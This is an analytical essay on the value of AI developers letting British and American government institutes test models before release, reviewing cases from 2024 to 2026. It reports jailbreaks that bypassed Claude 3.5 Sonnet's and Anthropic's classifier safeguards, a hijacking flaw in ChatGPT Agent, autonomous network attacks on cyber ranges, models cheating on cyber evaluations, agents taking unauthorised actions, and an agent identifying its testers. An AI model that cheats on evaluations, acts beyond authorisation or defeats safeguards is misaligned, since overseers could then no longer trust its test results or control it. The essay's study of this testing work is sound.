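Developers search for flaws themselves and hire others to help. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns, in addition to the British institute's work. Such testing would probably have found some of the institute's discoveries before the launch anyway, and the developer earns no credit for letting the institute find those.

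The best response is that the institute's testers know things the developer's staff do not, but the evidence for this is stronger for some flaws than for others. CAISI staff found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own tests had missed, which supports the case for outside expertise. They did so by attacking the product after its release, though early access had helped them understand how it worked. A strict critic would credit the discovery to testing in general, and only a small part of it to early access.

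A critic can also object that preparing special versions of a model and meeting testers every week takes up skilled engineers' time. If they would otherwise have worked on safeguards, that lost work should be weighed against the benefits of testing, but diverting them from the next product wouldn't make the public less safe.

### Does voluntary testing delay a law?

The remaining objection is that a developer's credit could be negative. If politicians decide that voluntary testing makes a law unnecessary, a company that cooperates may help to delay stronger protection. Suppose voluntary tests cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 5 basis points and a law would have cut it by 20. During each year of delay, the risk would then be 15 basis points higher than under the law, even if the tests were honest and thorough.

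Events in Britain give this argument some support. When the UK government founded the institute in 2023, it described understanding the risks better as a first step that would inform its regulation of AI. Ritchie recalls that Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto. The campaign group ControlAI says that Peter Kyle, as secretary of state, said Labour would work to make the companies' commitments compulsory. In November 2026 MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

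Narayan's evidence in July comes close to the argument that critics fear. Maynard asked him whether it was satisfactory to depend on the goodwill of American companies. The minister replied that cooperation had given Britain access that no other country outside the United States had, and asked what reason there was to switch to another method. He treated the success of the voluntary arrangement as a reason to be cautious about a law, though he did not rule one out.

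It is much harder to show that Britain would have legislated without the tests. Ministers also wanted AI investment, and governments often wait for a disaster before they impose safety rules. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the United States, which began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders campaigned for the 1926 federal law that introduced some certification, because they thought air travel could not succeed commercially without it.

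Like those aviation leaders, some AI developers now ask for regulation. Anthropic has asked for compulsory testing, and OpenAI wants federal legislation that would strengthen CAISI and have the national government lead the testing of the most advanced systems. A single national regime might also spare OpenAI from complying with many different state laws, so its support is not purely public-spirited. Still, it is hard to accuse a company of using voluntary tests to prevent a strict legal duty when it is lobbying for one. The accusation fits better when a company cites its voluntary tests as a reason not to legislate.

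Legislation could also damage existing cooperation, because companies might tell the institute less if they expected a regulator to use the information against them. To reduce this risk, Ritchie proposes keeping the institute and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share. ControlAI would instead make the institute the regulator, which would give the testers power over companies but might make companies less open with them.

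## The view that the main benefit is a more capable government

Ritchie and ControlAI disagree about who should regulate AI, but both of their proposals need officials who can evaluate a model. Some observers value that ability more than the result of any single test. Even if a company submitted ten models and never changed any of them in response to the results, the government would gain experienced staff, working tests, secure computers to run them on, and a fair idea of when a company is exaggerating.

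Ian Hogarth, who chairs Britain's AI Security Institute, stressed this early on. "First, we built state capacity", he wrote in its May 2024 progress report. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes this case in detail for the United States. It describes how the federal government reacted when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release of Mythos, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Experts had been warning of such models for more than a year, but the government had too few people who could act on the warnings.

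Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, blame the concentration of technical expertise in a handful of companies. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute gives a similar diagnosis in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, so the view has support well beyond people who want strict regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the British institute's technical staff its most critical asset and argue that the institute has much to offer besides pre-deployment testing.

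Writers who hold this view mostly want governments to build their own expertise. They do not work out how much credit a developer deserves. Anyone who uses their argument to assign credit has to show that the developer's cooperation helped produce that expertise.

### How testing prepares a government

Testing new models helps testers find flaws in their tests. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The institute also found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so a model that runs out of it can look less capable than it is. Testers can use these findings to correct later tests.

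The Institute for Progress expects a good set of tests to last for many years before it needs a major update. That looks optimistic for cybersecurity, where the British institute found that the length of the tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. If tests become outdated that quickly, a government needs a steady supply of new models to keep its skills current, and voluntary access from one developer in 2024 would not have been enough.

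Testers also learn how far to trust what companies tell them. According to the Institute for Progress, competition keeps much knowledge about advanced models secret, and the briefings American policymakers get tend to be "high-level and sanitized". British testers have attacked the internal monitors that leading companies use to watch their own AI systems. An official who has seen such a monitor fail will ask better questions when a company says it has one.

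Egan and colleagues want this knowledge to help governments notice new dangers, change policy quickly, and contain incidents. Suppose an attack disables a water company's control system, and a minister has to decide whether to ask a developer to shut off a model. The minister needs to know within hours whether the model could have carried out the attack alone. A team that has already tested the model can answer that, but without earlier testing the answer might take several weeks.

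A later law would need the same people, because if Parliament required developers to keep dangerous abilities under control, a regulator could not enforce that without a way to measure those abilities. Egan and colleagues recommend that the White House science office work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory testing, in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. In Britain, the institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

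This view complicates the complaint that voluntary testing delays a law. A country that legislated in 2023 would have had few people able to enforce its rules. Voluntary testing could postpone a law by two years and still leave the public safer, provided that politicians did eventually pass one and it worked much better than the earlier law would have.

### What the institutes have built

Britain's AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now lists more than 100. Its leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

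Funding matters because good tests use a lot of computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A government with early access to every model but little computing power could still underestimate what those models can do.

The institute's best-known product is Inspect, free software that it released in May 2024. Researchers can use Inspect to give a model a multi-step task, let it use tools, score the result and keep a full log. Because the same test can run on different models, their scores are easier to compare. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests.

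Other evaluators have chosen Inspect, which is better evidence of its quality than the institute's own description. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, abandoned its internal software for Inspect after a three-month trial, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, has built its testing platform on Inspect, and other government institutions also use Inspect.

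The playbook, published in June 2026, explains the less visible parts of the work, including how to contain a dangerous program, keep an audit trail of requests to companies' models, and host the largest open-weight models. A new government institute could copy much of this without repeating two years of engineering.

Secure facilities have been a weaker point, as shown when the agents took unauthorised actions during the institute's own cyber tests. On 1 October 2026 the institute acknowledged that it still had work to do on its security. A developer may reasonably ask whether a government can safely run the developer's most dangerous models.

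The American centre has much less money. The Institute for Progress puts the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The think tank estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one able to carry out all its tasks would cost $84 million. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise spending on the centre to $28 million in the 2027 financial year, which would pay for little more than the minimal version. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

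### Learning from released models

Governments could have acquired much of this expertise without early access. The British institute's Inspect software runs on public models. Its staff also ran an experiment in which they placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a closed test environment. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Staff learned something important about their own security, and no developer had to share an unreleased model.

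Testers can even learn some things better from open-weight models, because they can study the internal calculations that companies usually keep private. But these models are somewhat behind the leading closed ones, so testers who studied only open-weight models would be preparing for dangers that were already months old. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

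Government institutes could also test a closed model on the day it became public, which would leave them only weeks behind. Some dangers are easier to see after release, and GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* points out that certain risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system.

Still, those weeks can matter in an emergency. Suppose a team needs six weeks to understand a new model. If it starts on launch day, anyone can use the model for six weeks before ministers get good advice. Getting the model from the developer three weeks before launch would shorten that gap to three weeks.

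Early access matters more when a developer does not release a model to the public, as with Anthropic's Mythos models. The British institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). British officials would have learned nothing about these models by waiting for a public release.

A developer can also teach testers by supplying a model without safeguards, explaining how its monitors work, or describing how its staff use AI to build the next model. It could do all this a month after release. The depth of a developer's cooperation probably matters more for building expertise than whether testing starts before launch, though launch announcements usually mention only the timing.

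### Expertise that governments do not use

Skilled testers lower the risk only if people with power listen to them, and the American experience in 2026 was discouraging. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in the export controls on Anthropic's models and in the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic model, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

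People outside government may also have had less chance to use the centre's work. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) published his letter to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. Officials could still read unpublished findings, but a hospital deciding how to protect its computers could not.

Britain offers a better example. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about companies that were using AI to build their next models. They thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but stressed their uncertainty. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which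 he will chair, and called for an international agreement on independent checks of developers.

The institute clearly had the prime minister's attention, but it is harder to say how much its tests contributed. Burnham told MPs that he had also drawn on conversations with leading developers, and testing a finished model shows only part of how a company is building the next one. So far he has announced principles and a committee, which will not by themselves make any model safer.

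MPs had more trouble getting the institute's help. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had only that week confirmed a request, made almost two months earlier, to meet institute staff. The institute then proposed a date when members would be away. The committee was gathering evidence for its AI inquiry, so the delay kept expert knowledge from the MPs responsible for questioning ministers.

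Advice that a government ignores this year may still be useful next year, but expertise that nobody uses for several years loses much of its value because experienced people leave and tests become too easy. A fair estimate of the benefit has to include the chance that officials will consult the testers in time, which the American record suggests can be well below one.

### The developer's share

Much of the British institute's capability comes from taxpayers, who fund its salaries and computers, and from its staff. Staff often give up income to work there, since the institute pays less than private companies do, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. In the United States, federal pay tops out at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute calls a fraction of what industry offers even to average AI specialists. The developer contributes its models, its engineers' time and information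 that nobody outside the company has.

One can estimate a developer's share of the credit by asking what the government would not know if that company had refused. Using invented numbers, suppose the institute's expertise lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 10 basis points, and the same staff could have achieved 7 by studying released models. Early access then accounts for 3 basis points. If three developers provide early access, the testers would still learn most of the same lessons if any one of them dropped out. The reduction might fall only from 10 to 9.5 basis points, so that developer's counterfactual credit would be half a basis point.

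The share would be larger for a developer that offered something its competitors did not, such as a new kind of model or a close look at its internal monitors. It was probably also larger in early 2024, when the institute was small and inexperienced.

Some of the benefit comes from safer handling of other companies' models. In 2026, the British and American institutes jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models. Unlike a fix to one product, the skills testers gain on one company's systems can help them assess other companies' models, including those from developers that have never signed an agreement.

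This benefit could be counted twice by mistake. If a test that the institute improved in 2025 exposes a flaw in a 2027 model, the repair can count towards the expertise gained in 2025 or the test in 2027, but not both. Developers' other gifts should also be counted separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits may make the government more capable, but they are not a form of pre-deployment testing.

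## What early access changed

The British institute had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025, but in only a few cases can outsiders trace what the developer did next. Those cases fall into four classes:

- the developer delayed or limited a release because of the test;
- it changed a safeguard;
- the result informed the developer's rating of how dangerous the model was, if only by confirming it;
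- the test had no visible effect.

A delay or a better safeguard lowers risk directly. A rating lowers it only if the developer would have been less careful without it.

### The joint tests of 2024

Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after the American and British institutes tested it together. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes had a limited period of access and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch. They published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

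Each institute ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and of its safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, report that before the full tests, staff did a practice round on a separate set of tasks to find and fix faults in their own set-up that might lower the model's performance. The institutes also tested models that were already public, including the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for comparison.

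In December the institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, this time without any test of safeguards.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
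| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was far ahead of those already available to the public. Sonnet led in four of the five tests, but NIST warns that the smaller differences may fall within the margin of error. o1 led only on the public cyber challenges, where it solved three cryptography problems that no other model had solved.

The scores are also less precise than they look. In November no model solved more than 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, but in December one of the comparison models solved 46%. The institute may have got better results from the same model, changed its scoring, or added a model to the comparison. For o1, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36%, whereas the full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46%. On either figure, o1 did not beat the best comparison model.

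The American institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did worse than human experts in most categories. With specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 did about as well as the comparison models. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model.

The alarming results came from attempts to bypass Sonnet's safeguards. British testers took an attack they had prepared for the older Sonnet, based on a publicly known approach, and used it unchanged on the new model. On one public set of harmful requests, the new model complied 77.8% of the time on the first attempt. Over five attempts, it complied at least once with 97.8% of the requests. The older model had complied 98.7% of the time on the first attempt, but the drop does not prove that Anthropic improved its defences,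 because the testers had tuned the attack to the older model.

When Sonnet was working as an agent with software tools, a second, very simple attack raised the share of harmful tasks it agreed to do from 12.9% to 84.4%. American testers, using mostly public jailbreaks, got the model to comply with most of the harmful requests in every category they tried. The British institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

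Anthropic released the model anyway, and neither institute mentions any change the company made in response. The test therefore belongs in the class of tests with no visible effect. Anthropic may have made changes without announcing them, since the institutes tested a pre-launch version and warned that an updated one might behave differently. Anthropic later added classifiers to newer models, but it does not attribute them to the 2024 findings in its account of that work.

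The decision to launch was less reckless than it looks from the numbers, because the model behind those safeguards did worse than experts on most of the biology questions. Earlier research had also found the safeguards' weakness in other public models, and Anthropic could have tried the public attacks itself. So even if the institutes' findings had prompted a fix, early access would have deserved only part of the credit.

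The institutes shared their findings on o1 with OpenAI before the company released the model on 5 December, and published them on 18 December. The testing drew on government knowledge that a developer cannot easily hire. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at the cyber challenges and judged how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

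The model they examined differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. The tested version lacked some of the planned protections and often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its answers. The testers built workarounds but acknowledged that a version with better tool use might score higher. Because of these flaws, a reassuring result from the tested version is weaker evidence about the released model.

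Under the rule in its safety report for o1, OpenAI (2024) could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower. If government experts had found a much more dangerous ability, OpenAI would have had to explain why its own rating was right. They found that the model was on a par with its competitors, and the test had no visible effect on the launch.

### The safeguard work of 2025

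The next well-documented work was more productive. In a long collaboration with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse, the British institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI repaired flaws that the testers reported and used their jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving. The company found it especially useful that the institute tested the whole product as well as its parts. This exposed configuration errors that could let harmful material through without triggering moderation. A team that tests only the model can miss such errors, because each component may work properly on its own.

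By the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and would set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

According to OpenAI, the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. OpenAI does not report how often attacks succeeded before and after the changes, so outsiders cannot measure the improvement. It also does not say when it made each repair, but some were probably in place before the July and August launches, because the testers started with prototypes in May.

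OpenAI was looking for the same kind of flaw by other means. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with biosafety-related PhDs made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent for the company. Sixteen attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the findings helped its engineers make repairs before launch. VentureBeat still considers the British institute's deep access the real breakthrough.

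How much the institute added depends on how far its findings overlapped with those of OpenAI's other testers. Neither the institute nor OpenAI has published that overlap. If they did, outsiders could estimate the total number of flaws with a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and then count how many fish in a second catch have tags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's testers find 20 flaws and the institute finds 12, of which 6 are the same. The company found half of the institute's flaws, which suggests that it found about half of all the flaws, so the total would be about 40. The institute would have added 6, and about 14 would remain undiscovered. The true total would be higher if some flaws are easy for everybody to find, because the two lists would then overlap more than they would by chance.

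**ChatGPT Agent after its launch.** The American institute's best-known discovery was about a different danger in the same product. ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer and visit websites for its user, so anyone who hijacked it could do those things too.

CAISI's staff at first thought the two flaws they had found were harmless, because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. An attacker who did this could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

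This is an unusually clear case of government testing changing a safeguard. CAISI's team included experts in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and the attack required both kinds of expertise. But the flaws were in a product people were already using. If early access saved the team two weeks of learning, the developer's decision to grant it shortened the public's exposure by two weeks, and the rest of the reduction should be credited to the later testing.

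Both institutes also attacked Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic defence system designed to spot and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions, before and after deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

Anthropic let the testers start with an unprotected model and add the defences step by step. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they knew at once whether a change to an attack had helped. At critical times, they and Anthropic were in contact every day.

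The testers found several ways past the early classifiers, including one that avoided detection entirely, and Anthropic patched them. In response to a particularly sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the underlying weakness. The redesign is much more useful than a single patch because it protects against related attacks that nobody has tried yet and can carry over to later models. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards in September 2025.

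Anthropic does not say which flaws the testers found before deployment or whether its own staff had noticed any of them. The company runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, and it thinks these produce many varied reports while expert teams find the complex flaws. If that is right, the universal jailbreak that led to the redesign is the flaw Anthropic was least likely to have found without the institutes.

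Nearly all the detail about the work in 2025 comes from the two companies, which published their accounts on the same day. The AI Security Institute welcomed both accounts and referred its readers to them. NIST stated that the companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's research. The institutes therefore support the general claim, although they also benefit from being thought useful. OpenAI's account is easier to believe because it includes an embarrassing admission that strangers could have taken over its customers' sessions.

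### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

By 2026 the institutes were testing models that could do far more damage. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and did not offer it to the general public. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

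Britain's AI Security Institute measured Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities in two ways. The first was its usual set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find hidden flags. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second used a "cyber range", a simulated network on which testers can watch a whole attack. The Last Ones imitates a company's network, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

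The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model access, told it to attack, and did not penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks. It declined to say whether a well-defended company would be safe.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial part, so the failure was little evidence about whether it could attack a factory or a power station. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a later version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts by mid-May.

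There is no public evidence that the institute's results prompted Anthropic to restrict the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had done its own work on the model's cyber capabilities, and devotes a chapter of the model's safety report to them. The institute's test belongs among those that confirmed a rating.

That confirmation had some value because it came from an institute with nothing to sell. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and a company that sells AI does have a reason to make its models sound formidable. If the institute had found Mythos Preview no better at hacking than older models, critics would have had good grounds to ask why Anthropic was withholding it from the public. The institute also used its findings to urge organisations to install security updates and control access more strictly, which helps against attacks that use any model.

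The case for restricting Mythos Preview became harder to judge when OpenAI released a comparable model. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, again with no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of models becoming better at programming and more autonomous. A developer could therefore produce a model capable of dangerous cyberattacks without intending to, which makes it more important to test models that nobody designed for security work.

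The institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 had a more direct effect, because OpenAI updated its protections afterwards. This counts as a changed safeguard, but its value is uncertain because the institute was unable to check the last update.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Zero Energy range

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI had rated none of its models above "High" for cyber risk. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", which covers models that can hack well-protected systems unaided.

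OpenAI based this view on its own tests. SecurityWeek reports that Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, and found two previously unknown flaws by itself. It also escaped the protected area in which a browser runs, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

The rating mattered because OpenAI's rules required extra safeguards before it could release a Critical model. By the company's own measurements, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. It found many of the jailbreaks through automated testing.

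At least one private evaluator, Irregular, also examined the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Astra scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

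The British AI Security Institute later tested Astra against Zero Energy, a much better protected network, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Earlier test networks contained a weak path that the designers had left for the model to find. Zero Energy had none, so a model could get in only by finding a route that the designers did not know about.

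*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
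|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

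Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, a perfect record would occur less than one time in twenty. The evidence about other networks is weaker, because all the runs used the same one.

Several of the test conditions favoured the model. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems team reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders might have noticed the attack during the 15 hours a typical run took. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, which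 suggests that Zero Energy was not simply an easy target.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it later that month. GPT-6 Astra had been public since 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). The institute says its harder ranges date from after its April test of Mythos Preview, and this one took five months to build. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably attempted it after release, in which case early access deserves no credit for those attempts.

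The institute considers that its findings support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI could have seen the results for GPT-6.2 Astra before it rated that model, but as far as outsiders can tell, they did not change the rating. OpenAI had already rated the less capable predecessor Critical based on its own tests, and would almost certainly have given the successor the same rating without the institute's help.

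Defenders may have gained more than OpenAI did. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A hospital's head of IT is more likely to act on a warning from a government agency than on a developer's description of its own product. Early access brought that warning forward only slightly, because the institute published it after the launch.

### What the developers would have found themselves

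The following table sorts the tests by their most important visible outcome.

| Test | Outcome | Who describes the effect | Had the developer found the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | No visible effect | Nobody | Unknown, but similar attacks were public |
| o1, 2024 | No visible effect | Nobody | Unknown |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Safeguard changed | OpenAI, with the institutes' general agreement | Unknown overlap with its other testers |
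| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Safeguard changed | OpenAI, with NIST's general agreement | No |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Safeguard changed | Anthropic, with the institutes' general agreement | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Risk rating confirmed | British institute | Yes, in general terms |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Safeguard changed, last update unchecked | British institute | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Risk rating confirmed | British institute | Yes, in general terms |

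No test in the table led a developer to delay or limit a release. The best-known acts of restraint, Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's delay of Astra, appear to have resulted from the companies' own assessments. The American government forced or requested limits on other releases in 2026, but a developer gets no credit for obeying an order. There may be unpublished cases, since a company that postponed a launch by two weeks after a bad result might prefer not to tell its competitors.

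The institutes have made the clearest difference by attacking safeguards. When they measured what a model could do, they mostly confirmed what the developer already believed. A developer needs to know its model's abilities to sell it, and can run many of the same tests. But the people who design a safeguard tend to keep overlooking the attacks they missed when they designed it, and a fresh team is less likely to overlook them.

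A developer therefore deserves more credit for letting an institute attack its safeguards than for letting it measure what the model can do. Capability tests could still be decisive if a developer rated its model as safe and the institute showed otherwise, but this hasn't happened in any of the published cases. But all the developers in the table have large safety teams, and the institutes might find more to correct at a company that tests its own models less thoroughly.

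Anthropic refused to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and Ticong reports that the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. The refusal offers a rough way to check these judgements. If outsiders eventually find more serious flaws in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, which the institute did test, that would suggest that testing Mythos 5.1 would have helped. The comparison would be far from perfect, because the British test of Mythos 5 was incomplete and few people outside selected organisations can search either model for flaws.

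## Whether other developers followed

The first developers to let the institutes test their models before release may have encouraged rivals to do the same. If so, they could also deserve some credit for the resulting fixes to those rivals' models.

Other developers joined, but late and unevenly. The American institute had agreements with two developers in 2024 and with five by May 2026. In Britain, several companies promised access in 2023 and were slow to give it. Two of them have since each released an important model without letting the British institute test it first.

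### Who gave access, and when

The table gives separate dates for promising access, signing an agreement and sharing a model before release, because a company can take one of these steps without taking the next.

| Developer | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Promised access, June 2023; reportedly gave it by April 2024; shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release in March 2025; shared Gemini 3 early, by January 2026 | Agreement, 5 May 2026 |
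| Anthropic | Promised access, June 2023; reportedly had not given it by April 2024; shared a model early by October 2024; withheld Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Agreement, 29 August 2024; new terms by May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Promised access, June 2023; reportedly had not given it by April 2024; shared a model early by December 2024 | Agreement, 29 August 2024; new terms by May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Promised access, autumn 2023; agreement on testing and research, May 2026 | Agreement, 5 May 2026 |
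| xAI | Joined the Bletchley statement, November 2023; no early access known | Agreement, 5 May 2026 |
| Meta | Joined the Bletchley statement, November 2023; reportedly had not given access by April 2024; none known since | In talks, June 2026; accepted a separate White House framework, August 2026 |
| Amazon | Joined the Bletchley statement, November 2023; no early access known | No agreement known |
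| Mistral | Joined the Bletchley statement, November 2023; no early access known | No agreement known |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No early access known | No agreement known |

Some of the gaps may hide private arrangements, since British ministers refuse to say which models the institute receives.

Google DeepMind appears to have been the first to keep its promise, which it had made in June 2023 alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what the three companies would share. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the British institute test a model before release, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without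 giving the institute access first. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) is consistent with this account. It mentions pre-deployment tests on one frontier model, which the chancellor had announced in that year's Budget, but does not name the developer.

The companies gave Politico several reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. People at the developers also worried that testers might leak trade secrets or slow down a launch.

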